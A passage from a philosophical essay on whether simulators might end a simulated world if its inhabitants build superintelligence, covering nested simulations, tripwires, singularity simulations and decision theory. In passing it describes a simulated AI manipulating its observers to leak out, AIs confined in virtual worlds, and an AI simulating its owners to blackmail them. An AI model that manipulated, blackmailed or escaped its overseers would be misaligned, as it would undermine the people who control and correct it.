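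Premise 2 is thus very plausible for a civilization that turns planets into computers, but much less plausible for one that has merely built a superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligent AI ran on hardware performing $10^{20}$ operations per second. By the same estimates, simulating it would take about as much computing power as simulating between a thousand and a million additional people, and the world's population already grows by roughly 70 million a year. Nobody knows how much hardware a superintelligence would need, and it might well go on to build a great deal more, but the computing power needed to simulate it depends on its hardware rather than its intelligence.

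### Simulations inside simulations

Among the cases that would demand a lot of computation, philosophers have most closely examined a simulated civilization that runs its own ancestor simulations. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, starts from the fact that computers at the basement level must ultimately carry out every computation in every simulation, however deeply nested.

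Greene asks readers to imagine using a computer to simulate themselves working on that computer. The simulated computer would have to run a simulation too, which would contain another computer running another simulation, and so on, so the program would never finish. He calls this the hanging problem. Shortcuts that leave out unimportant parts of the computation don't help if each simulated computer still contains a further simulation. Even without an endless loop, simulating a civilization that has a computer like the simulators' own would use so much of their capacity that they couldn't run many such simulations at once, though they probably want to.

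The number of simulations grows very fast with each level of nesting. If the basement civilization runs a thousand simulations, and the people in each of these run a thousand more, there are a million at the second level and a billion at the third. If one human history takes $10^{36}$ operations, Bostrom's upper estimate, a single planet-sized computer could run the billion histories at the third level in about 17 minutes. The million billion histories at the fifth level would take about 32 years, and those at the seventh would take 32 million years. These figures count only the computation needed to simulate brains, and leave out the simulated computers at the levels in between. A basement civilization with a lot of computing power could therefore run some nested simulations easily, but even one with vastly more would have to stop the nesting within a few more levels.

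Greene points out that programmers normally terminate a program that loops forever or exhausts a computer's resources. Being careful with our own simulations wouldn't reassure us. If we programmed them to end just before their inhabitants started their own simulations, we would have evidence that our simulators had done the same to us. If we allowed a few levels of nested simulations, we would have to wonder whether our world was the last level allowed.

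*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* adds an indirect risk. A civilization could start only simulations that the underlying computers can handle and still be destroyed later because people inside those simulations started others. The paper calls the one that finally overloads the computers the "back-breaking simulation." For instance, if simulated people at the second level try to create a third, the overload could destroy the first level too. Simulators who understood this might terminate any simulation whose inhabitants tried to run one, long before computing resources ran out.

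If running ancestor simulations is this dangerous, civilizations that don't know whether they are simulated have a strong reason not to run any. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* concludes that mature civilizations probably don't run them, which is the second of Bostrom's three alternatives, and that we therefore lack good grounds for thinking that we are probably simulated. Greene also regards the danger as a reason to believe that our world is not simulated. A stronger case for fearing nested simulations therefore counts against premise 1, because it makes it less likely that anyone is simulating us and could shut us down.

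In an annotated list of writings on his argument, Bostrom replies that nearly every civilization would have to refrain from running simulations for this to work. If even a tiny fraction cared more about running them than about their own safety, or if a few individuals ran some against their civilization's interests, most people like us could still be simulated. For example, if one mature civilization in a million ignored the danger and ran a billion ancestor simulations, there would be a thousand simulations for every mature civilization. Bostrom's reply seems correct. The danger doesn't bring the probability that we are simulated close to zero, though it lowers that probability by an amount nobody can estimate well.

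### Risk from the worlds above

If nested simulations are common, our survival depends on the survival of many other civilizations. Torres (2014), in *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, argues that when any simulation containing ours ends, ours ends as well. This could happen without anyone deciding to shut it down. For example, if a civilization five levels above us went to war and a bomb hit the building that houses its computer, every world running on that computer would disappear.

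Torres also argues that we are probably far from the basement level. In the example with a thousand simulations at each step, about 99.9% of the simulated worlds in the first three levels are at the third. Each world above ours adds to the risk that ours will end. If each had an independent 1% chance per century of a disaster that stopped its computers, ten such worlds would give us about a 10% chance per century of disappearing with one of them, and a hundred would give us about a 63% chance.

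This danger has little bearing on whether to build superintelligence, because we can't prevent a war five levels up by slowing down our own research. Torres claims that if we run many simulations, we will learn that there are probably many worlds above us, and hence that our situation is more dangerous than we thought. The simulations would be evidence of the danger, but most of it would exist whether or not we ran them.

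Torres notes Bostrom's point that every nested simulation adds to the computing that the worlds above it must do. If simulators usually stop their simulations from running others, most simulated civilizations have only one world above them, and very little risk accumulates from accidents in higher worlds. This makes it hard to worry fully about both dangers, because the more strictly simulators prevent nesting, the fewer worlds there are whose accidents could end ours.

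### Cheaper ways to save computing power

Premise 3 seems to me much the most doubtful part of the argument — 

ending a simulation is only one of several ways to save computing power. In his FAQ, Bostrom suggests that simulators could step in to keep a simulated civilization from using excessive amounts of it. Or they could end the civilization soon after it began to do so, which wouldn't necessarily mean ending the individuals in it. Most simulated civilizations would then never run genuine simulations of their own.

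A cap on computing power matters much less to our decision than termination does. Under a cap, an attempt to build an enormous computer would fail, perhaps for reasons that looked to us like ordinary engineering trouble. We would lose only money and effort, so the possibility of a cap gives us almost no reason not to try.

If simulators ended the civilization but kept its people, how bad that was would depend on what happened to them next. Greene considers whether simulators might upload us to a paradise, and might even feel morally obliged to. He answers that people today disagree so widely about morality that nobody can predict the moral beliefs of a mature civilization, and he compares the hypothesis to "speculative theology". His objection is fair, but the same ignorance makes it hard to predict that simulators would be willing to kill everyone.

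Simulators could also run the simulation more slowly. The people inside wouldn't notice, because their thoughts and clocks would slow down too. The slowdown wouldn't reduce the total computation, but it would let the simulators spread it over as long a period as they like.

Greene discusses changing a simulation instead of ending it. He grants that programmers, who today find terminating a program simpler and safer than modifying it, might not always prefer termination. He objects to changes because of what he calls the relevance problem. Simulators may want to know how history would have gone under different conditions. If they alter the laws of physics so that simulation computers don't work, or alter people's psychology so that nobody wants to build one, they may no longer be able to learn anything about real history from the simulated one.

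Greene thinks we should take research simulations seriously because research needs so many runs. To find out what caused the First World War, simulators would have to run a very large number of histories with different starting conditions and look for trends. Someone who wanted to experience the war for entertainment would need only one or a few simulations. He concludes that we are at least no more likely to be in an entertainment simulation than in a research simulation.

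The seriousness of the relevance problem depends on what the simulators are studying. If they want to know what caused the First World War, tampering with twenty-first-century computers wouldn't affect the answer. They could cap our computing power freely, though they would also have little reason to keep the simulation going. If they want to know how civilizations behave as they approach maturity, a cap would ruin the experiment, but so would stopping it just before the period they want to study. These simulators have a reason to supply the computing power our development needs, at least until they have their data. Greene's relevance problem is therefore a clearer argument against tampering than for termination at the threshold of superintelligence.

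It also matters whether termination depends on an event or a date. In the same annotated list, Bostrom summarizes a 2006 paper by Peter Jenkins, who argued that simulators would avoid simulations within simulations by ending each one at the point in history when the technology to create them first became widely available. Jenkins estimated that this would be around 2050 and concluded that planning beyond that date is futile. If the simulators have fixed the date in advance, we can't postpone it by holding back any technology. The argument favours restraint only if they are waiting for the technology itself, which is ancestor simulation. We can then postpone termination by not developing it, and planning beyond 2050 isn't futile.

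### Whether the argument reaches AI

Greene thinks we have strong reasons not to create ancestor simulations, and supports this with a decision model about a programmer who can simulate her own past. Whether anything similar follows for AI depends on his answer to what he calls the "bad company" objection.

The objection is that every advanced technology adds to the computation needed to simulate us, as do population growth and exploring other planets. If the added computation is a reason not to run ancestor simulations, it also seems to be a reason to avoid all of these things, which is hard to accept.

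Greene grants that other technologies may carry some risk of termination but thinks the risk is different in kind. A huge computer that proves theorems or simulates billions of euphoric agents needs a bounded and, in principle, predictable amount of computation. With ancestor simulations, demand grows without bound unless someone checks it, because their inhabitants can run further simulations. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* similarly distinguishes simulations with conscious people in them from simpler ones, which need far less computation and don't lead to further levels.

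If Greene is right about this difference, his argument gives almost no reason to refrain from building a superintelligence that, like the theorem prover, runs no ancestor simulations. The argument could still bear on what kind of AI to build. A superintelligence might run detailed simulations of human history, perhaps to predict how people will behave, and someone who accepts Greene's reasoning would want to design it not to. They might also want it to predict behavior with methods that take less computation and don't create conscious copies of people.

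Nested simulations would not require unbounded computation from our simulators. Suppose we build a computer that performs $10^{30}$ operations per second. Simulating it takes about $10^{30}$ operations for each second of our time, whether it proves theorems or runs ancestor simulations. If people inside our simulations build computers and start simulations of their own, all of their activity still has to fit within the same $10^{30}$ operations per second. The innermost worlds would run extremely slowly, and some would never finish. That would be a problem for us and for anyone further in who was waiting for results, but our simulators would still need the same amount of computation for each second of our time.

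On this view, the hanging problem arises only for simulators who need every nested simulation to run to completion, or who let us keep building larger computers. The first group would need some special interest in what our simulations produce. Under the second group, we could build larger computers to prove theorems or train AI systems just as easily as to run simulations. Greene might reply that ancestor simulations would give us an unusually strong reason to want computing power. That may be true, but a superintelligence with ambitious goals could have a similarly strong reason without simulating anyone.

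This makes the bad company objection stronger. If simulators care how many resources a simulation uses, they should be concerned with the total amount of computing we do, and AI is risky to the extent that it uses a lot of hardware. Someone who took that seriously would have a reason to limit the growth of computing as a whole, but no particular reason to stop at a given level of intelligence. They would also have to worry about population growth.

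### How small a risk is small enough

Someone might accept all these doubts and still think that a small chance of termination justifies restraint. Greene's version of premise 4, which he calls the scientific-conduct premise, is that it is not rational to run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us.

Greene's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Before it opened, some members of the public feared that its collisions would create dangerous microscopic black holes, but a safety group concluded that they posed no threat. Greene argues that if the group had found a 1% chance of disaster, or perhaps even 0.001%, the research could have continued only if the rewards were extreme and no safer experiment could provide them.

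Greene disputes the idea that termination is less bad than other ways of dying out because conscious life would remain outside the simulation. He argues that extinction in an unsimulated world probably wouldn't end all life either, since many cosmologists expect the rest of the universe to contain plenty of it. Life surviving elsewhere would also do little to console the people being terminated.

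The rule is extremely demanding when applied to superintelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one-in-three chance that we live in a simulation, a one-in-ten chance that our simulators' resources are so tight that a superintelligence would strain them, and a one-in-five chance that they would then end the simulation instead of capping it or slowing it down. The chance of termination is then one in 150, or about 0.7%, hundreds of times greater than the smaller of Greene's two figures. By his rule, we shouldn't build superintelligence unless the rewards are extreme. Someone who compares expected values would still build it unless termination were about 150 times as bad as superintelligence is good.

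But a person who follows Greene's rule probably doesn't need to consider simulators to reach that conclusion. Superintelligence could also destroy us in ways that don't involve simulators. Bostrom's survey describes one that is given a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked. To satisfy the rule, developers would have to show that such disasters are exceedingly improbable. If they can't, the rule already forbids building superintelligence.

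The rule is also most convincing when doing nothing is safe. Leaving a particle accelerator switched off doesn't expose anyone to black holes, but we don't know that simulators would keep running a civilization that stopped developing. If they wanted to learn what happens when a civilization reaches maturity, one that had permanently decided not to would be an obvious candidate for termination. So an argument against building superintelligence has to compare the risk of building it with the risk of not building it, not just show that building it carries some risk.

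### The argument from fear

Simulators with unlimited computing power might still want to stop us if they were afraid of what we could build. Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, was responding to Chalmers's argument that superintelligence will arrive unless some defeater, such as a catastrophe, prevents it. As Chalmers summarizes the response, it goes roughly like this:

1. If a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and simulated people far outnumber unsimulated ones.
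2. In that case, we are probably simulated ourselves, and superintelligent beings created us.
3. They would probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them.
4. Therefore, if a singularity is likely, we will probably never reach one.

Prinz thinks we would be doomed if Chalmers's reasoning were right, but he also thinks that reasoning has problems. Chalmers can accept much of this without giving up his own conclusion, because destruction by simulators would be a defeater.

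For the argument to guide our decisions, we also have to assume that the simulators would leave us alone if we stopped short of superintelligence. That is plausible if fear is their only motive. Someone who accepts all of the premises has a reason to stop.

The first two premises rely on the simulation argument, and therefore on all its disputed assumptions, including that digital minds have experiences. They also assume that superintelligences would be interested in simulating people like us. Singularities could be common in the universe while hardly any of the resulting superintelligences ran ancestor simulations. Chalmers has some sympathy for this part of the reasoning, though, and replies to the third premise instead.

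Chalmers thinks the great majority of simulations in the history of the universe will quite likely run unobserved. Scientists already leave simulations running and look at the results later. Superintelligent beings might run millions of simulated universes at once, "leaving them to run overnight, as it were", and gather statistics at the end. The danger for them is leakage, in which something inside a simulation influences the world outside. Leakage is most likely when someone watches a simulation, because a clever inhabitant could then try to communicate with or manipulate the observer. Chalmers expects that superintelligent simulators could devise ways to prevent leakage from unobserved simulations, so these would pose little danger and the simulators would have no need to destroy us.

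Fear of a simulated superintelligence is a weak reason to expect simulators to destroy us, because they would have many options short of destroying the whole world that contains it. A simulated superintelligence can be far more intelligent than any human and still have no way to affect anything outside the simulation. The simulators also control its memory and surroundings, and they could rewind the simulation if something went wrong.

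Chalmers's reply doesn't address another fear that simulators might have. If they suspect that they live in a simulation too, they may worry that our computing will use up resources their own simulators have allotted to them. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* describes this kind of defensive termination. Preventing leakage wouldn't help, because the danger comes from the computing power needed to run us, not from anything we might do to them. But capping our computing would protect these simulators just as well as termination, and an AI that used little computing power would give them no reason to worry.

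Simulators could stop a simulation even if they weren't watching it. Computers routinely end unattended programs that use too much memory, and simulators could similarly set a tripwire, a condition that automatically ends the simulation when, for example, an AI inside it becomes intelligent enough. Ray Kurzweil has granted that a tripwire is possible but doesn't consider it a reason to halt progress.

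We don't know where a tripwire would be, which supports his view. Simulators could have set it at the first nuclear explosion or the first worldwide computer network, and we have passed both. To justify stopping before superintelligence in particular, we would need a reason to think that the simulators had put it there. One reason would be that they feared leakage, but they could then set the tripwire to respond only to attempts to get out. They could also program it to pause the simulation and save its state for inspection instead of deleting everything. That would preserve whatever data they had been running the simulation to collect, and the people inside wouldn't notice the pause.

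## Whether our world is simulated in order to study the singularity

Simulators might let a civilization reach superintelligence because they want to see what happens when it does. A singularity simulation is a simulation run to study how superintelligence arises. If we live in one, the main danger comes after the singularity, when the simulators have their data.

### Tallinn's argument

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, presented a detailed case for this idea at the 2012 Singularity Summit. *Why Now?* (Tallinn 2012) presents the case as a cartoon about Fred, a programmer who learns from the television news that his work may decide the fate of the universe.

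If you win a lottery at odds of one in ten, you should be glad, but if you win at odds of one in $10^{60}$, you should suspect that you have misunderstood the rules. Tallinn thinks that living just before the singularity looks like the second case, so perhaps we have misunderstood the rules of the universe. In the version of the singularity he describes, machines turn all available matter into computers. This would make it the most important moment since the Big Bang, and the era after it would last at least a trillion trillion times as long as the era before it.

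He then compares human experiences to cars on a highway. Slow lanes hold more cars, and each car spends longer in them, so a driver at a random moment is probably in a slow lane. Similarly, your experiences are probably of a kind that the universe produces in large numbers. Fred should be much less surprised at his position if something produces many lives like his.

Tallinn assumes that the physical world is computable, so that a mind is an algorithm that could run on other hardware, and that the universe is big enough to contain many copies of each of us. He points out a weakness here, which is that in an infinite universe we could pair rare experiences one to one with common ones and conclude that neither kind outnumbers the other. He answers that people lose lotteries far more often than they win them, so either the universe is finite or frequency matters even in an infinite one.

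Next he uses Bostrom's three alternatives. He finds universal extinction too pessimistic. He also doubts that mature civilizations would all lose interest in simulating history, since scientists keep building bigger simulations of the universe and a superintelligence might have no other way to predict and plan. That leaves the third alternative, so the count must include simulated lives as well as physical ones.

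This still doesn't explain why simulators would choose our century. Tallinn suggests that superintelligences would want to communicate with each other. But light is slow for a mind that thinks so fast, and signals can never reach the most distant parts of the universe. A superintelligence could instead build a simulation of another one and talk to that. If the other did the same, the result might be indistinguishable from a real conversation. To find partners worth talking to, it would have to search through possible superintelligences by simulating the histories that lead to them.

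A tree search would simulate many histories leading to a singularity with the least computation. The simulator runs one history up to the singularity, goes back a little, runs it forward again with a small change, then goes back further, and so on, so that each shared stretch of the past runs only once. Suppose the search starts a century before the singularity and splits every history in two at the start of each decade. It ends with 1,024 superintelligences. Simulating their histories separately would take 10,240 simulated decades, but the tree takes only 2,046. About half of those, 1,024, are the last decade before a singularity. This concentration is the "traffic jam" that would make Fred's position ordinary.

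Tallinn presents this as a hypothesis and expects more convincing ones to follow. Dainton's *On singularities and simulations*, published the same year (2012), also connects the two ideas, but without relying on a search for other minds. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the journal issue containing the paper, Dainton takes a singularity seriously and concludes, from his own version of Bostrom's argument, that the chance that we already live in a virtual world may be higher than it seems. This argument would give superintelligences a part in producing simulated people without implying that they prefer to simulate the years just before a singularity.

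Some people doubt Bostrom's argument because they think experience requires a brain. Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, argues that simulated lives could be common even if computers can't sustain consciousness, so that view alone doesn't rule out the possibility that our lives are simulated.

### Which simulations would be most common

Communication is only one motive for studying singularities. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) reviewed the reasons an advanced civilization might have for simulating people and guessed how many simulations each would require. They don't assume that the simulators are our descendants. An alien civilization, or an AI it built, could also simulate a species like ours, so human extinction wouldn't rule out our being in a simulation.

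Some of their estimates are:

| Purpose | Number of simulations |
|---|---|
| Confining an early AI in a virtual world | ten to thousands |
| Letting an AI simulate its owners in order to blackmail them | ten to thousands |
| Working out what humans value | a few |
| Producing training data for an AI | a few may be enough |
| Resurrecting people who have died | one may be enough |
| Testing how a singularity turns out | perhaps trillions |

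They also expect many "Fermi simulations", though they give no number. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a universe with so many planets. An alien AI would face the same puzzle and could simulate many civilizations to learn how often they destroy themselves and what kinds of AI the survivors build. For instance, it might simulate a nuclear arms race between two powers many times and count the wars. These simulations would start from conditions that make a catastrophe quite likely, since they are meant to study catastrophes. Singularity simulations would contain many catastrophes too, because other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology, develop at about the same time as advanced AI.

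This typology depends heavily on the estimate of trillions of simulations. The estimate comes from a scenario in which Turchin and colleagues imagine a benevolent AI that wants every potentially hostile AI to suspect it is in a simulation, so that it will be afraid to harm humans. That takes a very large number of simulations. An AI that only wanted to know how singularities usually turn out could stop when more runs no longer changed its estimates, and it is hard to see why that should take trillions.

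Turchin and colleagues expect most singularity simulations to end soon after the event, because the simulators will have their answer and the new superintelligence will soon take a great deal of computing power to simulate. They think a Fermi simulation could reasonably cover about 150 years, from the start of the twentieth century to the singularity, which would put the end of the simulation around 2050.

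They also apply a version of the doomsday argument. If you are at a random point in the life of your simulation, you are probably near the middle, so it will probably last about as long again as it already has. A simulation that began in 1900 would then end around 2150. The method is very rough, and nobody knows when our simulation started, if there is one. Overall, they estimate that our simulation would end within tens to hundreds of years, whatever happens in it.

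They make an exception for resurrection simulations, in which a benevolent AI recreates people from the past and moves them to an afterlife when they die. The inhabitants therefore survive the simulation's eventual end. They also think a benevolent AI created in a singularity simulation might merge with the AI running it.

Simulations used for deterrence are unlikely to end quickly, however. To find out whether an AI would harm humans, simulators have to let it act for a while after it becomes powerful. If trillions of simulations exist for that purpose, most singularity simulations continue past the point where Turchin and colleagues expect them to stop.

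### A misaligned AI as the simulator

*Our Reality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that our universe is probably a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence that uses everything it can get for some goal of no value to humans, such as making paperclips. As it spreads through space, it may meet other superintelligences. It wants to know what they will be like so that it can decide how many resources to put into weapons and perhaps start trading before they meet. Species that evolved naturally vary less than the AIs they might build, so it starts by simulating the species to see what AIs they create.

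According to the post, this would explain why we live near the singularity, why the simulator allows so much suffering (it doesn't care), why history lacks a satisfying plot, and why humans are rushing to build something that may kill them. A simulator that wants a large sample of dangerous AIs would run fewer simulations of species wise enough to build only safe ones.

The breadth of this explanation is partly a warning sign. The post treats the world's complexity as evidence that the simulator is modelling reality accurately, and the simplicity of physical laws as evidence that it is saving computing power, though it admits that the second point counts against the first. The simulator doesn't have to be a paperclip maximizer. One commenter notes that a superintelligence that shared its creators' values would also want to know about its rivals.

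A more serious difficulty is that the simulator may not need us. Another commenter points out that engineers don't simulate airplanes molecule by molecule. If the simulator only wants to know what kind of AI humans would build, a much simpler model might be enough, perhaps one without any conscious people. The post lists this among the reasons it could be wrong. The difficulty also applies to Tallinn's argument, because simulations without experiences don't make experiences like ours any more common.

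### Why years and not seconds

The tree search predicts how close to the singularity we should expect to be. In the example above, the histories split once a decade, and about 3% of simulated time falls more than fifty years before the singularity. If they split every day instead, half of all simulated days are the last day before the singularity, and the chance of finding yourself more than a year before it is about one in $10^{110}$. If simulators minimized the computation by splitting histories at the last moment, we should expect to be seconds away from the singularity. But people have been reading about Tallinn's argument since 2012, and the singularity he had in mind hasn't arrived.

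One reasonable reply is that two histories that differ only in their last second would produce nearly identical superintelligences, so splitting them so late would teach the simulators very little. Who builds the first superintelligence, and why, may matter more, and decisions made decades earlier could affect that. Simulators who searched intelligently would split histories at the points where the differences matter.

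But this makes the argument much less informative. We don't know which differences would matter to the simulators, so we don't know how often they would split the histories. The tree could put most people seconds, decades or centuries before the singularity. The tree is compatible with our position, but no one could have predicted our position from it.

The tree is also weaker evidence about the future than it seems. A second tree could match the example up to our decade but continue for one more, with another 2,048 simulated decades before the singularity. Both trees would contain 1,024 versions of our decade. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare the trees by the number of people in our position or by the share of people who are in it. If we compare numbers, finding ourselves here favours neither tree. If we compare shares, it favours the first by two to one, because our decade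 makes up half of the first tree and a quarter of the second. Even that is only modest evidence that the singularity will come soon, and what we know about actual progress in AI should matter more.

### Whether the surprise needs explaining

About 100 billion people have lived so far, and about eight billion of them are alive now. Being alive in this century is therefore not very surprising if we compare ourselves only with people up to the present. It becomes astonishing only when we add the enormous number of minds that might exist after a singularity. But those minds would know that the singularity had already happened. If we should compare ourselves with people who can wonder whether a singularity is coming, most of the surprise disappears, and with it this reason to suspect that we are simulated.

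If we do count the later minds, our early position is evidence for any hypothesis on which there are few of them, and some of these hypotheses don't involve simulators. Civilizations like ours may usually die out at about this stage, or the singularity may never happen, or it may matter less than Tallinn thinks. The winner in his lottery story learns only that he has misunderstood the rules in some way. In our case, one of the rules we may have wrong is that a singularity is coming.

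Some people's positions are more surprising than others'. Tallinn's Fred lives at a special time and may also decide how it ends. Turchin and colleagues estimate that about a thousand people work to prevent global catastrophes, and suggest that simulators might simulate only such people in full and everyone else crudely. They warn, though, that these people should be compared with those who know about the simulation argument, and that the two groups overlap a lot. If not many more people know about the argument than work to prevent catastrophes, it isn't surprising for someone who knows about it to be doing that work. They add that people tend to overestimate how special their own position is.

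Bostrom makes a similar point about very famous or influential people. If simulators run many partial simulations that include only the people who interest them most, those people have an extra reason to think they are simulated. He calls the reasoning behind this "murky". It also wouldn't apply to the rest of us, since we don't have to explain the coincidence of being one of those people.

### Whether simulators would be interested

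Merriam (2021) argues in the one-page paper *Why we are almost certainly not in a computer simulation* that nobody would bother to simulate us. Anyone able to simulate our universe would in effect have had a singularity of their own. They could make themselves almost arbitrarily intelligent in almost no time, and would then lose interest in us almost immediately.

This is a confident version of Bostrom's second alternative, in which mature civilizations converge strongly and almost all of them lose interest in ancestor simulations. Merriam gives no reason why greater intelligence should remove the motives that Tallinn and *Our Reality* describe. A superintelligence might want to know what else is out there because the information is useful, even if it didn't find us fascinating.

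Intelligence might instead remove the need for simulation. The better a mind can predict how civilizations behave, the less detail it has to simulate. *Our Reality* allows that superintelligences may be able to predict each other without simulating anyone's history, perhaps because they all converge on similar behaviour, and that a superintelligence may conclude it will never meet another one. A motive to study singularities is quite plausible, but it doesn't establish that the most efficient way to study them involves simulating billions of conscious people.

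Even simulators interested in the singularity may not run our history that far. In a March 2001 e-mail exchange with Robin Hanson, Robert Bradbury suggested that simulations might exist to show how many civilizations "crash and burn" at the singularity, or what makes some of them give up dangerous technology. Hanson (2001) granted that many simulations might go that far, but replied that the later part of each would take vastly more resources than the earlier part. Simulators should therefore run many more versions of our period than of what follows. If going through the singularity takes a thousand times the resources needed to reach our time, simulators who devote equal resources to both kinds will run a thousand short simulations for every long one, and nearly everyone in our position would be in a simulation that never reaches the singularity.

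This doesn't refute Tallinn's argument, because in his tree search every branch continues until it produces a superintelligence. But it does mean that singularity simulations could be outnumbered by simulations that need less computation and serve other purposes, such as studying the twentieth century or entertaining someone for an evening.

### The advice to be interesting

Hanson (2001) was mainly concerned with entertainment in *How To Live In A Simulation*, the essay that he and Bradbury were discussing. He supposes that our descendants will make simulations for much the same reasons people do now, and guesses that the vast majority will tell stories or entertain.

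He imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, run for one night so that one person from the future can attend. It contains only the building and the people visible from it. A simulated guest who wanted to live as long as possible would have no reason to save for retirement, but would try to keep everyone at the party and entertained.

We don't know anything so specific, but Hanson thinks that the possibilities favor some choices over others on average. If many simulations are short, you should live more for today and care less about the distant future. If simulators like drama, you should be entertaining. If they play the parts of famous people, you should keep the famous people around you happy. If they prefer worlds that resemble their own past, you should make your world look as if it will become rich, because theirs did. If they are interested in important events,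 you should try to take part in some.

Ray Kurzweil applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligence. According to an October 2005 review on the website Fourmilab, his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) argues that the most likely reason for simulators to switch us off is boredom, and that working towards a singularity protects us because it would certainly not be boring. The reviewer replies that a singularity could get us switched off by using too much computing power, and imagines a child in the simulators' world who notices a game has slowed down, finds that our simulation is responsible, and kills it.

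Bostrom was dismissive of such advice. New Scientist (2002) quoted him as saying that anyone who changed their life because of the simulation argument would be "a mad loony". He later judged Hanson's considerations to be weak and partly offset, a milder view that is easier to defend.

Some of the offsetting appears within Hanson's essay. He advises people to join pivotal events because simulators will want to keep watching. But he also says you might try to keep an especially interesting event from ending, since the simulation may end soon afterward. That is a serious problem for Kurzweil's argument, because a singularity may be the simulators' best reason to watch our world, and its end may be the best time for them to stop.

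Hal Finney, a member of the same mailing list, objected more generally in an e-mail to Hanson (2001) that speculations like these depend heavily on what the simulators want. He counted 21 ifs in the essay. Hanson can reply that he needs only averages over possible motives, but some motives have conflicting implications for superintelligence, so the average depends on how common each one is.

### Whether to hurry

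In a singularity simulation that ends when superintelligence arrives, a ten-year delay in building it would give everyone inside up to ten more years. In a simulation run for entertainment, viewers might give up after, say, five more dull years, whereas a singularity now would keep them watching for longer, say 25 years. The inhabitants would then lose 20 years because of the delay. With these invented numbers, delay is better on balance if simulations of the first kind are more than twice as common as simulations of the second kind.

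Kurzweil's advice therefore works only if simulators who bore easily are fairly common and would stay interested for a long time after a singularity. Neither seems likely. Such impatient simulators probably wouldn't have watched much of human history, unless they started recently. The years before a singularity, with companies and governments arguing over whether to allow it, probably aren't dull either, so we wouldn't have to hurry to keep the simulators interested.

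Hanson joked that people who want rich descendants should hope they live in a simulation. In an e-mail reply, Bostrom (2001) raised the related problem that simulators might shut down a simulation that uses too many resources. He said the best case would therefore be that mature civilizations don't run ancestor simulations, since we could then become a mature civilization without anyone switching us off.

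If we live in a singularity simulation, refusing to ever build superintelligence may not keep it running either. *Our Reality* predicts that the simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to a superintelligence or make sure that they will never create one, because both outcomes settle the question. It might even end if we guaranteed that we would build only one particular type of superintelligence. People who wanted the simulation to continue would have to leave the outcome open as long as possible. One commenter therefore suggests pausing AI temporarily, so that the simulator has to wait.

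The benefit of such a pause is easy to exaggerate. If there is a one-in-three chance that we live in a simulation, and half of all simulations end when superintelligence arrives, a ten-year pause gives each person less than two extra years on average. For someone with forty years left to live, that is worth about as much as reducing the risk of dying in a catastrophe by four percentage points. So if a pause would make superintelligence much safer or much more dangerous, that effect would matter more than these extra years.

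We might also care about what the simulators learn. Tallinn gives this as one reason to keep behaving as if the world were physical, because simulators presumably want the results, so our actions affect their world. But helping them could be a mistake. For example, if the simulator is a paperclip maximizer preparing for its rivals, an accurate picture of what humans build could help it defeat those rivals.

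Tallinn's other reason is that some of our copies live in the physical universe, where nobody supervises what they build. In a deterministic world these copies do whatever we do, so if we rushed to create a superintelligence to entertain simulators, they would rush to create one too.

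## Choosing when simulated copies face the same choice

If copies of us exist who reason as we do, our decisions are evidence about theirs. This matters most for the decision to run ancestor simulations, because what our copies decide may determine whether we are copies ourselves. Greene analyzes a simplified case in which a programmer simulates only her own life.

### Margaret's program

Margaret is a computer scientist writing a program that will simulate her past millions of times, with different starting conditions and chance events. Each simulation takes only a few seconds to run, but nobody inside it can tell it from unsimulated reality. The simulated Margarets write the program too, and each has to decide whether to run it. To prevent simulations within simulations, the program ends any simulation in which Margaret decides to run it. A simulated Margaret who decides not to run it lives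 out a natural lifespan.

Once the program is finished, Margaret would find the results immensely rewarding. But she may be one of the simulated Margarets, in which case running it will end her life. Greene gives the outcomes these values:

| | At the basement level | In a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| Margaret refrains | 0 | 0 |

He deliberately overstates the value of the results by making them as good as termination is bad.

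### Two ways to calculate

Evidential decision theory weights each possible outcome of an option by its probability given that you choose that option. In effect, the best option is the one you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice would cause. The theories disagree when a choice is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, gives the example of an election in which your own vote won't change the result, but people like you will vote for the better candidate if and only if you do, and she will probably win only if they do. You should vote according to evidential theory, but causal theory favors spending the time on something more useful.

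Take the evidential calculation first. If Margaret runs the program, the original Margaret at the basement level ran it too, because either she is the original or she exists only because the original ran it. Suppose the program creates a million copies and they all choose as she does. Then 1,000,001 Margarets run the program and only one of them survives, so the value of running it is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1{,}000{,}000 \times (-1)}{1{,}000{,}001} \approx -0.999998$$

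Refraining is worth 0, so she should refrain. This holds even if the copies are much less alike. If only 1% of them run the program, there are still 10,000 doomed Margarets for every original, and running it is worth about −0.9998. The calculation assumes that she is equally likely to be any of the Margarets who run the program. Someone who follows Weatherson in rejecting Bostrom's indifference principle could reject that assumption.

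Under causal theory, Margaret's choice can't affect whether she is simulated. What matters is her credence that running the program would cause her termination, which in her case equals her credence that she is simulated. If we call it $t$, the value of running the program is $(1 - t) - t$, which is positive only if $t$ is below one half. If termination is $L$ times as bad as the results are good, the value is $(1 - t) - Lt$, and running the program is better only if

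$$t < \frac{1}{1 + L}$$

For someone who thinks termination is a thousand times as bad as the results are good, the threshold is about 0.1%.

### A decision that undermines itself

Margaret has trouble settling on a value for $t$ because whichever option she leans towards, the other starts to look better. If she expects to run the program, she should conclude that the original ran it, that she is almost certainly one of the copies, and that running it would kill her. If she expects to refrain, for reasons that the original would share, she should conclude that the original refrains too. No simulated Margarets then exist, so she is the original and can safely run the program.

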